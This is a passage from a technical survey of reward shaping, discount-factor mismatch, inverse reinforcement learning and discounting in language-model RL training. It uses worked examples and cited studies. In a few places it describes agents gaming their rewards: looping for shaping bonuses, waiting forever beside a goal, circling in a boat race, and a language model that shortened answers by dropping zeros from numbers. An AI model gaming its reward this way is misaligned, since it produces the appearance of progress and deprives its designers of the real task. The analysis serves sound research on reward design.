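These are the same terms in a different order, so both agents change their estimates by the same amount. After any shared sequence of experiences, their estimates still differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect an agent that chooses by comparing its estimates for the actions. Nearly all standard agents choose this way, including those that usually pick the action with the highest estimate and otherwise pick one at random.

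Shaping is therefore a way to give the agent a first guess at the values. The best potential would be the optimal value function itself, because every shaped value would be zero and the agent would have almost nothing left to learn. Klassen describes how Ng, Harada and Russell approximated this function in a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time and each step costs 1. They divided the number of cells to the goal by 0.8 and negated the result. For a version with flags to collect in order, they estimated the remaining cost from the number of flags left.

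Wiewiora concluded that a designer whose agent stores a separate value for each state should set the initial values instead of using shaping rewards. A neural network is harder to initialise this way, so shaping may still help there. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that in actor-critic methods, once the critic has learned the shaped values, the advantage of each move is the same as without shaping. Shaping changes the actor's guidance only while the critic's estimates are still wrong.

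The equivalence also explains how a potential can harm learning. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, initial values below the true ones can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic initial values keep that time polynomial. The agent keeps visiting a state it overrates until it corrects its estimate, but it may avoid a state it underrates and never correct the mistake.

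### Adding a constant to the potential

The overall level of the potential matters, as well as its differences between states. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) examines the first update an agent makes. If every estimate starts at Q₀, this update moves an action's estimate towards R + γQ₀, where R is the reward including shaping. The estimate rises only if R is greater than (1−γ)Q₀. For shaping to guide the agent from the start, the estimate should rise for moves to a higher potential and for no others.

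Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, all estimates start at zero, and good moves earn an additional shaping reward of 0.05. A good move then has a total reward of −0.95, so its estimate falls below those of the actions the agent hasn't tried. The agent therefore tries all of them before returning to the good one.

Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding the constant b/(γ−1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which raises the reward for each non-terminal move by b. In the example, setting b to 1 cancels the step cost and, with γ at 0.95, lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. The terminal potential has to stay at zero, so the agent receives an extra 20 points on the step that ends an episode, whether or not it has reached the goal.

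Both effects appeared in their gridworld. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, only the value of b that matched the initial estimates led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. With a penalty of 1 per step, again only the matching value worked, but some runs learned very quickly and others not at all. The failed runs kept returning to a place where a time limit had once ended the episode, because the last step there had earned a large shaping reward.

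They then trained DQN on two standard control tasks. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of -1, the agent solved the task reliably only with b at 0 or 1, and 1 was better. In Cart Pole, which gives 1 point for each step that a pole stays upright, shaping helped when b was zero or negative. Performance stayed close to zero for every positive b they tried, possibly because a positive b rewards the agent when the pole falls. The constant b therefore determined whether the agent learned the task, even though it can't change the best policy.

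No constant added to a smoothly varying potential can make every small improvement earn a positive shaping reward. With γ at 0.99, progress from a potential of 0.80 to 0.805 earns 0.99 × 0.805 − 0.80, or about −0.003. Müller and Kudenko reduced this problem by using 32 to the power Φ as the potential. At this γ, any rise in Φ of more than about 0.003 then earns a positive reward, whatever the starting level. For that threshold to be the same everywhere, the constant b has to match the step rewards and initial estimates.

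### What 160 training runs showed

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect of different potentials on PPO in 160 training runs. Their agent had 324 steps to reach a goal across a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line with one opening. The line was a wall in one task and lava in the other, and entering the lava ended the episode with no reward. The layout changed in every episode, and the agent had no memory and saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area.

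One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest open path. The researchers divided each by its value at the start, so both began at −1. The table shows the average success rate over the whole of training, with ten runs for each figure:

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7-by-7 | 56% | 45% | 84% |
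| Lava, 5-by-5 | 44% | 45% | 79% |
| Wall, 7-by-7 | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Wall, 5-by-5 | 94% | 82% | 65% |

The shortest-path potential helped where the agent had trouble finding the opening. With lava, a 7-by-7 view and no shaping, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended before the agent had crossed the line. The shortest-path potential led the agent through the opening, while the straight-line potential could lead it towards the lava. With a wall and the larger view, agents already did well without shaping, so there was little to gain.

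The researchers also tested the simple bonus, which rewarded agents only for getting closer. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned either task, and nearly all ended up going in loops. Agents collected about 11 points of bonus in an episode that ran out of time, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 points of shaping reward with the potential-based version. Both versions used the same straight-line distance, so the failure came from the form of the bonus.

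Potential-based shaping also made deaths more common early in training in the lava task. The terminal potential of zero applied to the lava as well as to the goal. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential was −0.5, so stepping into the lava earned a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and succeeding earned the same discounted total of shaping rewards, so dying was never the best policy, but an untrained agent had not learned that yet. During the first 500,000 steps with the 7-by-7 view, agents died in 23% of episodes without shaping, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line potential. Giving cells next to the lava a lower potential did not improve learning. The opening lay in the same row as the lava, so this change may also have discouraged the agent from using it.

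Another side effect came from the discount factor. The shaping reward can be split into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part measures progress. The second is positive whenever the potential is negative, so an agent at the start earned 0.01 per step for standing still. Without discounting, that adds up to 3.24 over 324 steps, compared with about 0.1 in a successful 20-step episode. This can't change the best policy, because the discounted sum still cancels over a whole episode. But PPO learns from estimates over much shorter stretches, and the software rescaled rewards according to their observed spread.

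This per-step reward may explain part of the worst result in the table, but not all of it. With a wall and a 5-by-5 view, three of the ten agents trained with the shortest-path potential went in loops and never learned. In those runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than successful ones, about 2.6 compared with 2.1. Adding 1 to every non-terminal potential turned the reward for standing still into a penalty, but two of ten agents still never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may have been unable to learn the shaped values because they depend on the agent's position in the whole grid, and the agent saw only a small part of it.

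The study was small, with two simple tasks, ten runs per condition and a single set of PPO settings. In the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly beat no shaping with the smaller view, but its advantage was only just statistically significant with the larger view. That potential also requires a full map, which a designer may not have. The researchers chose the metrics and main comparisons in advance, which makes those results more reliable, but they designed the test with the added constant after seeing the loops.

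### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the best policy stays the same if the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The move into a state then adds the same number that the move out subtracts, so the potentials along the path still cancel. The potential never has to converge, which Devlin and Kudenko showed using random potentials that changed throughout training. However, Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because initial values can't reflect later changes to the potential.

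Advice about actions is harder to express as a potential. Suppose a designer wants to encourage action a in state s and gives that pair a potential of 1 and all others 0. Without discounting, the agent receives 0 − 1 = −1 for taking the recommended action, so the advice discourages it. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed learning a suitable potential instead. The designer writes any bonus A(s, a), and the agent learns a second value function Φ with −A as its reward. Once that function has settled, its Bellman equation gives

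γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

The shaping reward therefore equals the designer's bonus on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that the best policy would stay the same if Φ started at zero. In a 20-by-20 grid with a bonus for moving right or down, an agent trained with the shaping reward learned faster than one trained without the bonus. An agent that received the bonus directly got worse over time.

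*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, exposed an error in the proof. Shaping lowers each action's value by the current Φ(s, a), not by Φ's initial value of zero. Because this amount differs between actions, it can change which action looks best. This follows from the equation above, because if the shaping reward ends up equal to the bonus, the agent is maximising the original reward plus the bonus, which the potential was meant to prevent.

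The original experiments used only helpful advice, so they did not reveal the problem. Behboudian and colleagues tested the 2015 method on a 2-by-2 grid with advice that led away from the goal. It did not reach the best policy, even with more exploration. Adding the current Φ(s, a) back when the agent chose its action fixed this. However, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent without advice, even when the advice was good. With helpful advice, Φ becomes more negative over time, so the correction takes away more than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

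Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), doesn't change the rewards. The agent learns the value of the advice separately and adds it to the action values when choosing what to do, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training. PIES sped up learning with good advice and recovered from bad advice. But the researchers chose how fast the weight fell based on how good the advice was. In the small grid, it reached zero after 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good has to guess how fast to lower the weight.

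### Bonuses that depend on the agent's own values

PIES and the potential-based methods had trouble in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. To make progress, agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This bonus can distort their behaviour by leading them to also seek out danger for its novelty, known as "dancing with skulls". *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to keep the bonus without changing the best policy.

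One earlier method takes back the whole bonus at the end of the episode. To cancel a bonus from the first step, the final penalty has to grow by a factor of 1/γ for every step in between. With γ at 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps later has to be about 23,000 times the bonus. The penalties grew so large that the agent never scored a point. Taking each bonus back one step later worked better, but agents still did worse than with the unmodified bonus. PIES did well at first, then declined as the weight on the bonus approached zero halfway through training.

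Forbes and colleagues instead change the bonus only when it would affect which actions look better than the current policy. Their agent learns separate values for the game's rewards and the bonuses. Suppose the current policy is worth 5 in game rewards and 1 in bonuses, while some action is worth 4 in game rewards and 3 in bonuses. The action is worth less in game rewards but looks better overall, by 7 to 6. The method cuts the action's bonus by slightly more than 1, so that the action looks slightly worse than the current policy. If an action is worth more in game rewards but looks worse overall, the method raises its bonus.

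This does not contradict the necessity proof, because the adjustment depends on estimates of the task's values, not only on the transition. The guarantee holds only if the value estimates are accurate and the training algorithm does not settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. The best version, which phased in the adjustments as the estimates improved, significantly outperformed the unmodified bonus over 20 runs, but the evidence covers only this game.

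### Potentials written by language and vision models

Language models can also supply the potential. The rewards that Wang and colleagues obtained from Claude Haiku 4.5 were not potential-based, so no proof ruled out the circling they observed. If a program instead asks the model to score each state and uses the scores as the potential, the best policy stays the same even when the scores are wrong.

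*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) applies this approach to tasks with a sparse reward at a goal. A model that processes both images and text helps judge how close each state is to the goal. The method sets terminal potentials to zero and keeps improving the other potentials during training, which Devlin and Kudenko's result allows.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) derives potentials from Qwen 2.5, an open-weight language model. The paper notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering the agent away from useful parts of the environment. It provides no evidence that the model's potentials speed up learning because, to save computation, the pilot experiment did not use shaping.

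Suppose a model wrongly gives a dead end a potential of 100 in a task where reaching the goal is worth 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent behaves as if its initial value estimate for the dead end were 100 higher. If each update removes 0.1% of the error, bringing it below 1 takes about 4,600 updates. If the model instead gives the only route to the goal a potential of −100, the agent may avoid that route throughout training.

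Potential-based shaping also guarantees only that the best policy under the original reward stays best. If circling in a lagoon already yields a higher return than finishing a boat race, it still will after shaping.

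## When the reward and the discount factor do not match

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only if it contains the discount factor that the agent itself uses. Suppose the designer builds the shaping reward with γ₁ and the agent discounts with γ₂. The shaping reward then splits into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is correct shaping for this agent, so its potentials cancel along any path. The remaining term, (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), acts as an ordinary reward on every step. The agent gains by staying in states with a high potential if γ₁ is higher than γ₂, and loses by staying there if γ₁ is lower.

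The leftover is small on each step, but it accumulates. If an agent stays forever in a state with a potential of 1, the leftover adds up to a discounted total of (γ₁ − γ₂)/(1 − γ₂). With γ₁ at 0.99 and γ₂ at 0.95, this total is 0.8, nearly as much as the potential.

### An agent that never finishes

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 is next to a goal that gives a reward of 0.5. Its current state has a potential of 1, and the goal has a potential of 0, as the rule for terminal states requires. The agent can finish or wait where it is.

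With correct shaping, finishing gives 0.5 + 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −0.5. Each step of waiting gives 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01, for a discounted total of −1 if the agent waits forever, so it finishes. Suppose the designer leaves out γ and rewards the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Finishing still gives −0.5, but waiting gives 0, so the agent never finishes. A better training algorithm would not help, because waiting is the best policy under this reward.

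The plain difference is the shaping reward for an agent with γ at 1. The table shows this case along with two other mismatches:

| γ in the shaping reward | Agent's γ | Finish now | Wait forever | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.5 | −1 | Finish |
| 1 (plain difference) | 0.99 | −0.5 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Wait |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | −0.5 | −10 | Finish |

### Progress rewards that leave out γ

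Many natural measures of progress are plain differences, such as the number of metres a robot has moved closer to its target, the rise in the percentage of a job completed, or the change in a game's score since the last step. The forward speed of a simulated runner is another, since it is the change in position divided by the duration of a time step. These rewards suit a designer who thinks in undiscounted totals, because they add up to the overall progress over an episode. The mismatch appears when the agent trains with γ = 0.99.

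The damage depends on the potential's value at the end of the episode. When a designer rewards each reduction in distance, the potential is minus the distance, which is zero at the goal. The last step earns a positive reward, and the agent has no reason to wait beside the goal. But the potential is negative everywhere else, so the leftover penalises each step in proportion to the distance, which can lead the agent to avoid a necessary detour.

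Suppose a robot is 5 steps from a goal worth 1, but a wall blocks the way. It has to walk 30 steps away from the goal and then 35 steps towards it by another route. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each step closer and −1 for each step away, and γ is 0.99. After discounting, the steps away total −26.0, the steps closer total 21.9, and the goal adds 0.5. The trip is therefore worth −3.6, so the robot stays at the wall. With correct shaping, the trip would be better than staying by 0.5, the discounted value of the goal.

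### Retuning γ after writing the reward

A mismatch can also arise later, if a designer tunes γ in the training code after writing a correct shaping reward into the environment's code with γ at 0.99. In the example next to the goal, lowering the agent's γ to 0.95 makes waiting worth −0.2, so the agent waits instead of finishing. This happens whenever the agent's γ is below 0.98.

Raising γ without updating the shaping reward can make failing immediately worth more to an agent than reaching the goal. Suppose the agent's γ is now 0.999, and it has to walk another 100 steps, with the potential staying at 1, before the final move to the goal. With the old shaping reward, reaching the goal is worth −1.40. Ending the episode immediately in a failure, with no reward and a terminal potential of 0, is worth −1, so the agent does better by failing. If the designer rebuilds the shaping reward with 0.999,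 reaching the goal is worth −0.55 and becomes the better choice.

Testing several values of γ with a fixed shaping reward therefore changes both how the agent discounts the task and what the agent is rewarded for. Calculating the shaping reward from the agent's current γ avoids the second change. The same precaution applies when a designer shortens the time step and raises γ to compensate, or when γ rises on a schedule during training. An agent that learns several value functions with different discount factors needs a separate shaping reward for each.

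### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Instead of writing a reward function, a designer can use inverse reinforcement learning to search for one that explains a demonstrator's behaviour. Some researchers use this method to copy an expert's skill, and a wrong reward then does no harm as long as the copy performs well. Others use it to learn what a person values, so the inferred reward has to be right.

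The search needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a demonstrator's reward leads to their actions. The usual models assume nearly optimal behaviour. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the action's value under the best policy and β sets how consistently the demonstrator picks the better action. When β is 2, an action worth 1 more than another is 7.4 times as likely. Since Q depends on γ, the program has to assume a discount factor for the demonstrator.

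Suppose a person with γ at 0.95 faces the earlier choice between 1 now and 10 after 49 more steps, where waiting is worth 0.81. Given β and the immediate reward, a program can calculate the 0.81 from how often the person waits. With γ set to 0.99, it estimates the later reward at about 1.3 instead of 10. With γ set to 0.955, it estimates 7.7. The estimate improves as the program's γ approaches the true one, but only because the later reward is the single unknown.

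### Why a small error in γ can be enough

When the reward can take any form, no such improvement is certain. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proved that a program with the wrong γ can't guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate still presumed that similar discount factors would lead to similar policies, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that this is not guaranteed. If potential-based shaping does not affect a behavioural model, the model is not robust to any error in γ, however small. The theorem holds in any environment where the choice of action sometimes affects what happens next.

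The standard models meet this condition. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choices depend only on the differences between action values, which shaping leaves unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited data from such a demonstrator can't distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it.

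Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with three states. From the start, an agent can go directly to the end or pass through a middle state. Giving the middle state a potential of x adds γ₁x to the reward for the first move of the detour and subtracts x from the reward for the second. For a demonstrator who discounts with γ₁, these changes cancel, so the demonstrator's behaviour places no limit on x. For an agent that discounts with γ₂, they change the detour's value by (γ₁ − γ₂)x. Suppose γ₁ is 0.99, γ₂ is 0.98 and the direct route is better by 3 under the true reward. If x is 1,000, the potential adds 10 to the detour's value, making the detour look better by 7.

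The full proof uses a reward that consists only of shaping, and the negative of that reward. A demonstrator whose γ matches the shaping behaves identically under both. At any other γ, the shaping terms don't fully cancel, and what remains makes the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. A program that infers the reward from the demonstrator's behaviour has to give the same answer in both cases, so its answer can't be close to both rewards.

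An error in β is harmless by comparison. It multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

### How much the worst case says about practice

The theorem measures error with a distance called STARC, which removes shaping and other changes that don't affect the ranking of policies, rescales both rewards to the same size and compares them. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in reverse. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that with a wrong γ, no program based on these models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, so the guarantee is no better than for an unrelated reward.

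The rescaling helps explain why a tiny error in γ is enough. The rewards in the proof contain no task, so a leftover of 0.0001 is all there is to compare, and the rescaling enlarges it to full size. In a reward with a real task and moderate potentials, the same leftover would matter little. One bad pair of rewards also breaks the guarantee, even if a program does well on nearly all others, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. A program biased toward small or simple rewards would be unlikely to select a potential of 1,000.

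The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict the typical error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) contains no experiments. It cites a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them.

Restricting the rewards that the program considers can remove the bad pairs, as long as the true reward is still included. Requiring the reward to depend only on the current state and action is not enough, because an averaged form of shaping still meets that requirement. Skalse and Abate (2023) give the extreme case of a reward on a single transition, and argue that γ then no longer affects which policies are best. This is true when policies differ only in how soon they reach the reward, but not when a faster route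 is riskier. For example, if a fast route reaches the reward on the next step with probability 0.6, and a slow route is certain to reach it 49 steps later, the slow route is better at a γ of 0.99 and much worse at 0.95.

Several experts' behaviour can reveal more about a reward than one expert's. If two experts share a reward but have different discount factors, shaping that does not affect the first expert's behaviour can affect the second's, so the second's behaviour can expose it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) cite earlier proofs that two known, distinct discount factors can determine the reward up to a constant. They studied the harder case in which the discount factors are unknown, as with doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. For one standard model, they proved that a wrong set of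 discount factors fits either no reward or exactly one, up to a constant, and that this reward may be wrong. In their tests with more than two experts, only a few sets of discount factors fitted any reward. This result is encouraging, but it relies on the experts sharing a reward that depends only on the state.

A deliberately wrong γ can even help with imitation. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) found that when expert data are scarce, inferring the reward with a γ below the expert's often leads to a better policy. This is because fewer policies can fit the data by chance when γ is lower, the same reason Jiang and colleagues gave for planning. Xu and colleagues recommend learning γ together with the reward through cross-validation, which tests each candidate on demonstrations kept out of training.

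This does not contradict the theorem, because Xu and colleagues judge the policy that the inferred reward and γ produce together, not whether the reward matches the expert's or would still work with another γ. Skalse and Abate show that even a program that knows the demonstrator's γ exactly can't guarantee that the reward it infers will lead to the right policy at a different γ. A designer who reuses an inferred reward should therefore keep the γ that came with it, or test the reward again after changing γ.

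### People who do not discount exponentially

All of these models assume exponential discounting, but hyperbolic discounting often describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for buying a membership, then −16 for exercising, then 30 for enjoying the benefits, and the person divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 for going home.

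The same reward can therefore produce three kinds of behaviour. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* person buys the membership and then goes home instead of exercising. A *sophisticated* person foresees the change of mind and never joins. A program that observes a person must account for which kind of person they are, as well as how they discount.

Even a program that knows both, and has unlimited data, can't recover enough of the reward to find the best policy for an agent that discounts differently. Skalse and Abate prove this for nearly every environment with episodes of limited length, unless the two ways of discounting shrink a reward by the same factor over the first step. That factor is 0.5 for the person at the gym and 0.99 for an agent with γ at 0.99, so the result applies to this pair. If the first factors match but later ones within an episode's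 possible length do not, the inference still fails in at least one environment.

Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when a program assumes the wrong kind of discounting. In the gym example, the naïve person buys a membership and goes home. A program that assumes exponential discounting and nearly optimal behaviour might wrongly infer from this that the person enjoys buying memberships.

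## Discounting and step rewards in language model training

Language models also learn to solve mathematics problems by trial and error. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes correct answers more likely. The designer still has to choose a discount factor and decide whether to reward progress. Unlike in robotics, the usual choice is a γ of 1 and a reward only for the final answer.

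### Writing an answer as a series of actions

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is an action. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The reward is 1 for ending with a correct answer and 0 at every other step.

With γ at 1, the expected return is the probability of answering correctly, which is also the task metric. The length limit keeps the return finite, so discounting is not mathematically necessary. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1 and that researchers have rarely explored other values.

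Answers are also long enough for ordinary discount factors to greatly shrink the reward. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 for a correct 500-token answer would shrink to 0.0066. With γ at 0.999 it would shrink only to 0.61, but many answers are far longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a school mathematics contest. At that length, the reward would be about one ten-billionth with γ at 0.999 and 0.10 with γ at 0.9999.

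There is less to gain from a low γ, too. In robot control, a lower γ limits the errors that build up through bootstrapping. Many designers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no learned value function and does not bootstrap. It samples several answers to each question and gives each answer this advantage:

A = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

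If three of four answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so training discourages the correct steps in a wrong answer as much as the mistake.

### When a shorter answer wins

Suppose one policy answers in 200 tokens and is right half the time, while another takes 1,000 tokens and is always right:

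| γ | Right half the time, 200 tokens | Always right, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At 0.999, the best choice is the policy that gets half the answers wrong. The order reverses at a γ of about 0.9991.

More generally, extra reasoning increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by a larger factor than discounting shrinks the reward. With γ at 0.9999, a model can use up to 6,931 more tokens to raise that chance from 50% to 100% before its expected reward falls, but only 110 to raise it from 90% to 91%. With γ at 0.999, the limits are 693 and 11. A model that is already fairly accurate will therefore tend to drop its final checks first.

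A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whatever its length, so discounting does not directly discourage long wrong answers. A fixed penalty per token does, and it can make giving up early the best choice on a hard question, as with the agent that jumped off a cliff to avoid a per-step penalty.

### Accuracy first, length second

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a γ close enough to 1 shortens answers without this loss of accuracy. They write the expected return of a policy as

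p × [1 − (1−γ)(L − 1)] + error

Here p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct answers. As γ approaches 1, the term with L shrinks towards zero, so the policy with the highest p is best, and a smaller L breaks ties. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore as accurate as possible and, among the most accurate policies, gives the shortest correct answers on average. The theorem holds for any finite set of candidate policies, so the network does not have to be able to represent every policy.

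How close γ must be to 1 depends on the question and the candidates. The error in the formula is at most (H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)²/2, where H is the length limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, γ has to be about 0.99997 before this bound falls below 0.01. This is a worst-case bound, so a lower γ may be safe. Ayoub and colleagues point out that for any finite set of questions, some γ is high enough for all of them, but a new question can need a higher one. The theorem describes the best policies but does not guarantee that training will find them.

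They tested discounting by training four open models with GRPO. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and the other tests are harder:

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ below 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
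| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.00% | 10.67% | 891 | 700 |

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B used 22% fewer tokens with no change in accuracy. On AIME 2025, Phi-4 used 37% fewer tokens, and its accuracy appeared to rise from 14.0% to 19.3%. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain is 1.6 problems on average over five evaluation runs. Phi-4 also lost 1.2 percentage points on OlympiadBench. The results are good evidence that discounting can shorten answers with little or no loss of accuracy, but weak evidence that it improves accuracy.

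### What it took to make discounting work

As safeguards, Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reward for a correct answer, leaving a separate reward for correct formatting at full value, and based the discount only on the tokens inside the reasoning, which the model marks off with tags. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed, or shortened the answer by dropping zeros from long numbers.

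The third safeguard penalized the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. If the model changes too fast, it can collapse, learning to stop early and losing its ability to reason. The researchers updated the copy periodically, so the penalty slowed these changes without preventing them.

GRPO may add to this danger. Suppose both sampled answers to a question are correct, one in 200 tokens and the other in 400. With γ at 0.9999, their discounted rewards are 0.980 and 0.961. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small gap into advantages of +1 and −1. The answers would get the same advantages if one were right and the other wrong. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap.

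The reported accuracy also depends on how the researchers chose γ. They first tuned the other settings for training without discounting, then tried several discount factors. They reported the factor that gave the shortest answers among those whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run. The results show that a suitable γ existed for each model and dataset, but not that a designer could have picked it in advance. In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy.

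This tuning takes a lot of computation because it requires one full run without discounting and then several more to search for γ. The researchers also adjusted the number of sampled answers where shorter answers gave the discounted runs less text to learn from, so that the total amount of text was comparable. In those cases, discounting saves computation only after training, when people use the model.

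### Discounting by turn

A model that plays a game or uses tools takes several turns, and the designer has to decide what counts as one action. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) compare three choices in *GEM*, a software environment for training such agents: a token, a complete response, or the whole interaction. Many researchers choose the whole interaction because it makes GRPO easy to apply. The episode then has one action, so γ is effectively 1 and the agent gets only one reward. Applying GRPO separately to each turn would require several continuations from every turn, so the number of samples would grow exponentially.

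Liu and colleagues treated each response as an action and used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that weights each action by the return that followed it. They normalized each return by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. This method works with any discount factor γ and with rewards on any turn.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the game revealed whether the number was higher or lower. Agents with a smaller γ took fewer turns, and the average approached 5.6, the base-2 logarithm of 50, which the researchers take as the optimum for binary search. The agents still had a little room to improve, because a perfect binary search needs at most six guesses and sometimes finds the number early, for an average of 4.9.

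Discounting is much less risky in a number-guessing game than on a long written answer. An agent that keeps narrowing the range will find the number, so it doesn't have to give up accuracy to save turns. Episodes also take few turns, and with γ at 0.9 per turn, a reward on the sixth turn keeps 59% of its value. If each turn were 200 tokens long, the same discount would be about 0.9995 per token, so a published γ is hard to interpret unless the paper also says what counts as one action.

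### Does discounting suppress the signal that matters?

Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, argue against any γ below 1 in language model training. The reward usually arrives at the end of the answer and is all or nothing, so discounting shrinks the signal that training depends on. They reject schedules that raise γ towards 1 for the same reason, and because a changing γ would keep altering the scale of the rewards and could make training less stable.

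Li and colleagues also show that TRPO's theoretical guarantee of improvement is unusable when γ is 1. The guarantee holds only if each update limits how much probability it moves between actions in any state. In their version, the limit is (1−γ)/(8γ), or about 0.13% when γ is 0.99. When γ is 1, the limit is zero, so the model cannot learn without exceeding it. They conclude that designers should drop this formula and set the limit by hand, as PPO and GRPO do in effect. Choosing γ = 1 therefore removes one sensitive setting from the objective, but the training algorithm still has a hand-set limit on its updates.

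They argue against discounting but don't test the argument with an experiment, and how strong it is depends on the algorithm. If all the answers to a question are equally long, discounting multiplies every reward in the group by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. In an algorithm that uses the raw return, the factor remains. With γ at 0.9999, a correct answer of 500 tokens is worth 0.95 and one of 20,000 tokens is worth 0.14, so training would give hard questions that need long answers about a seventh of the weight of easy ones.

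Ayoub and colleagues answer the objection for outputs of up to about 1,300 tokens, if the designer tunes γ, but not for outputs of 20,000 tokens or more, where the same discount factor would do far more damage. A γ of 1 is still the safer choice for long reasoning.

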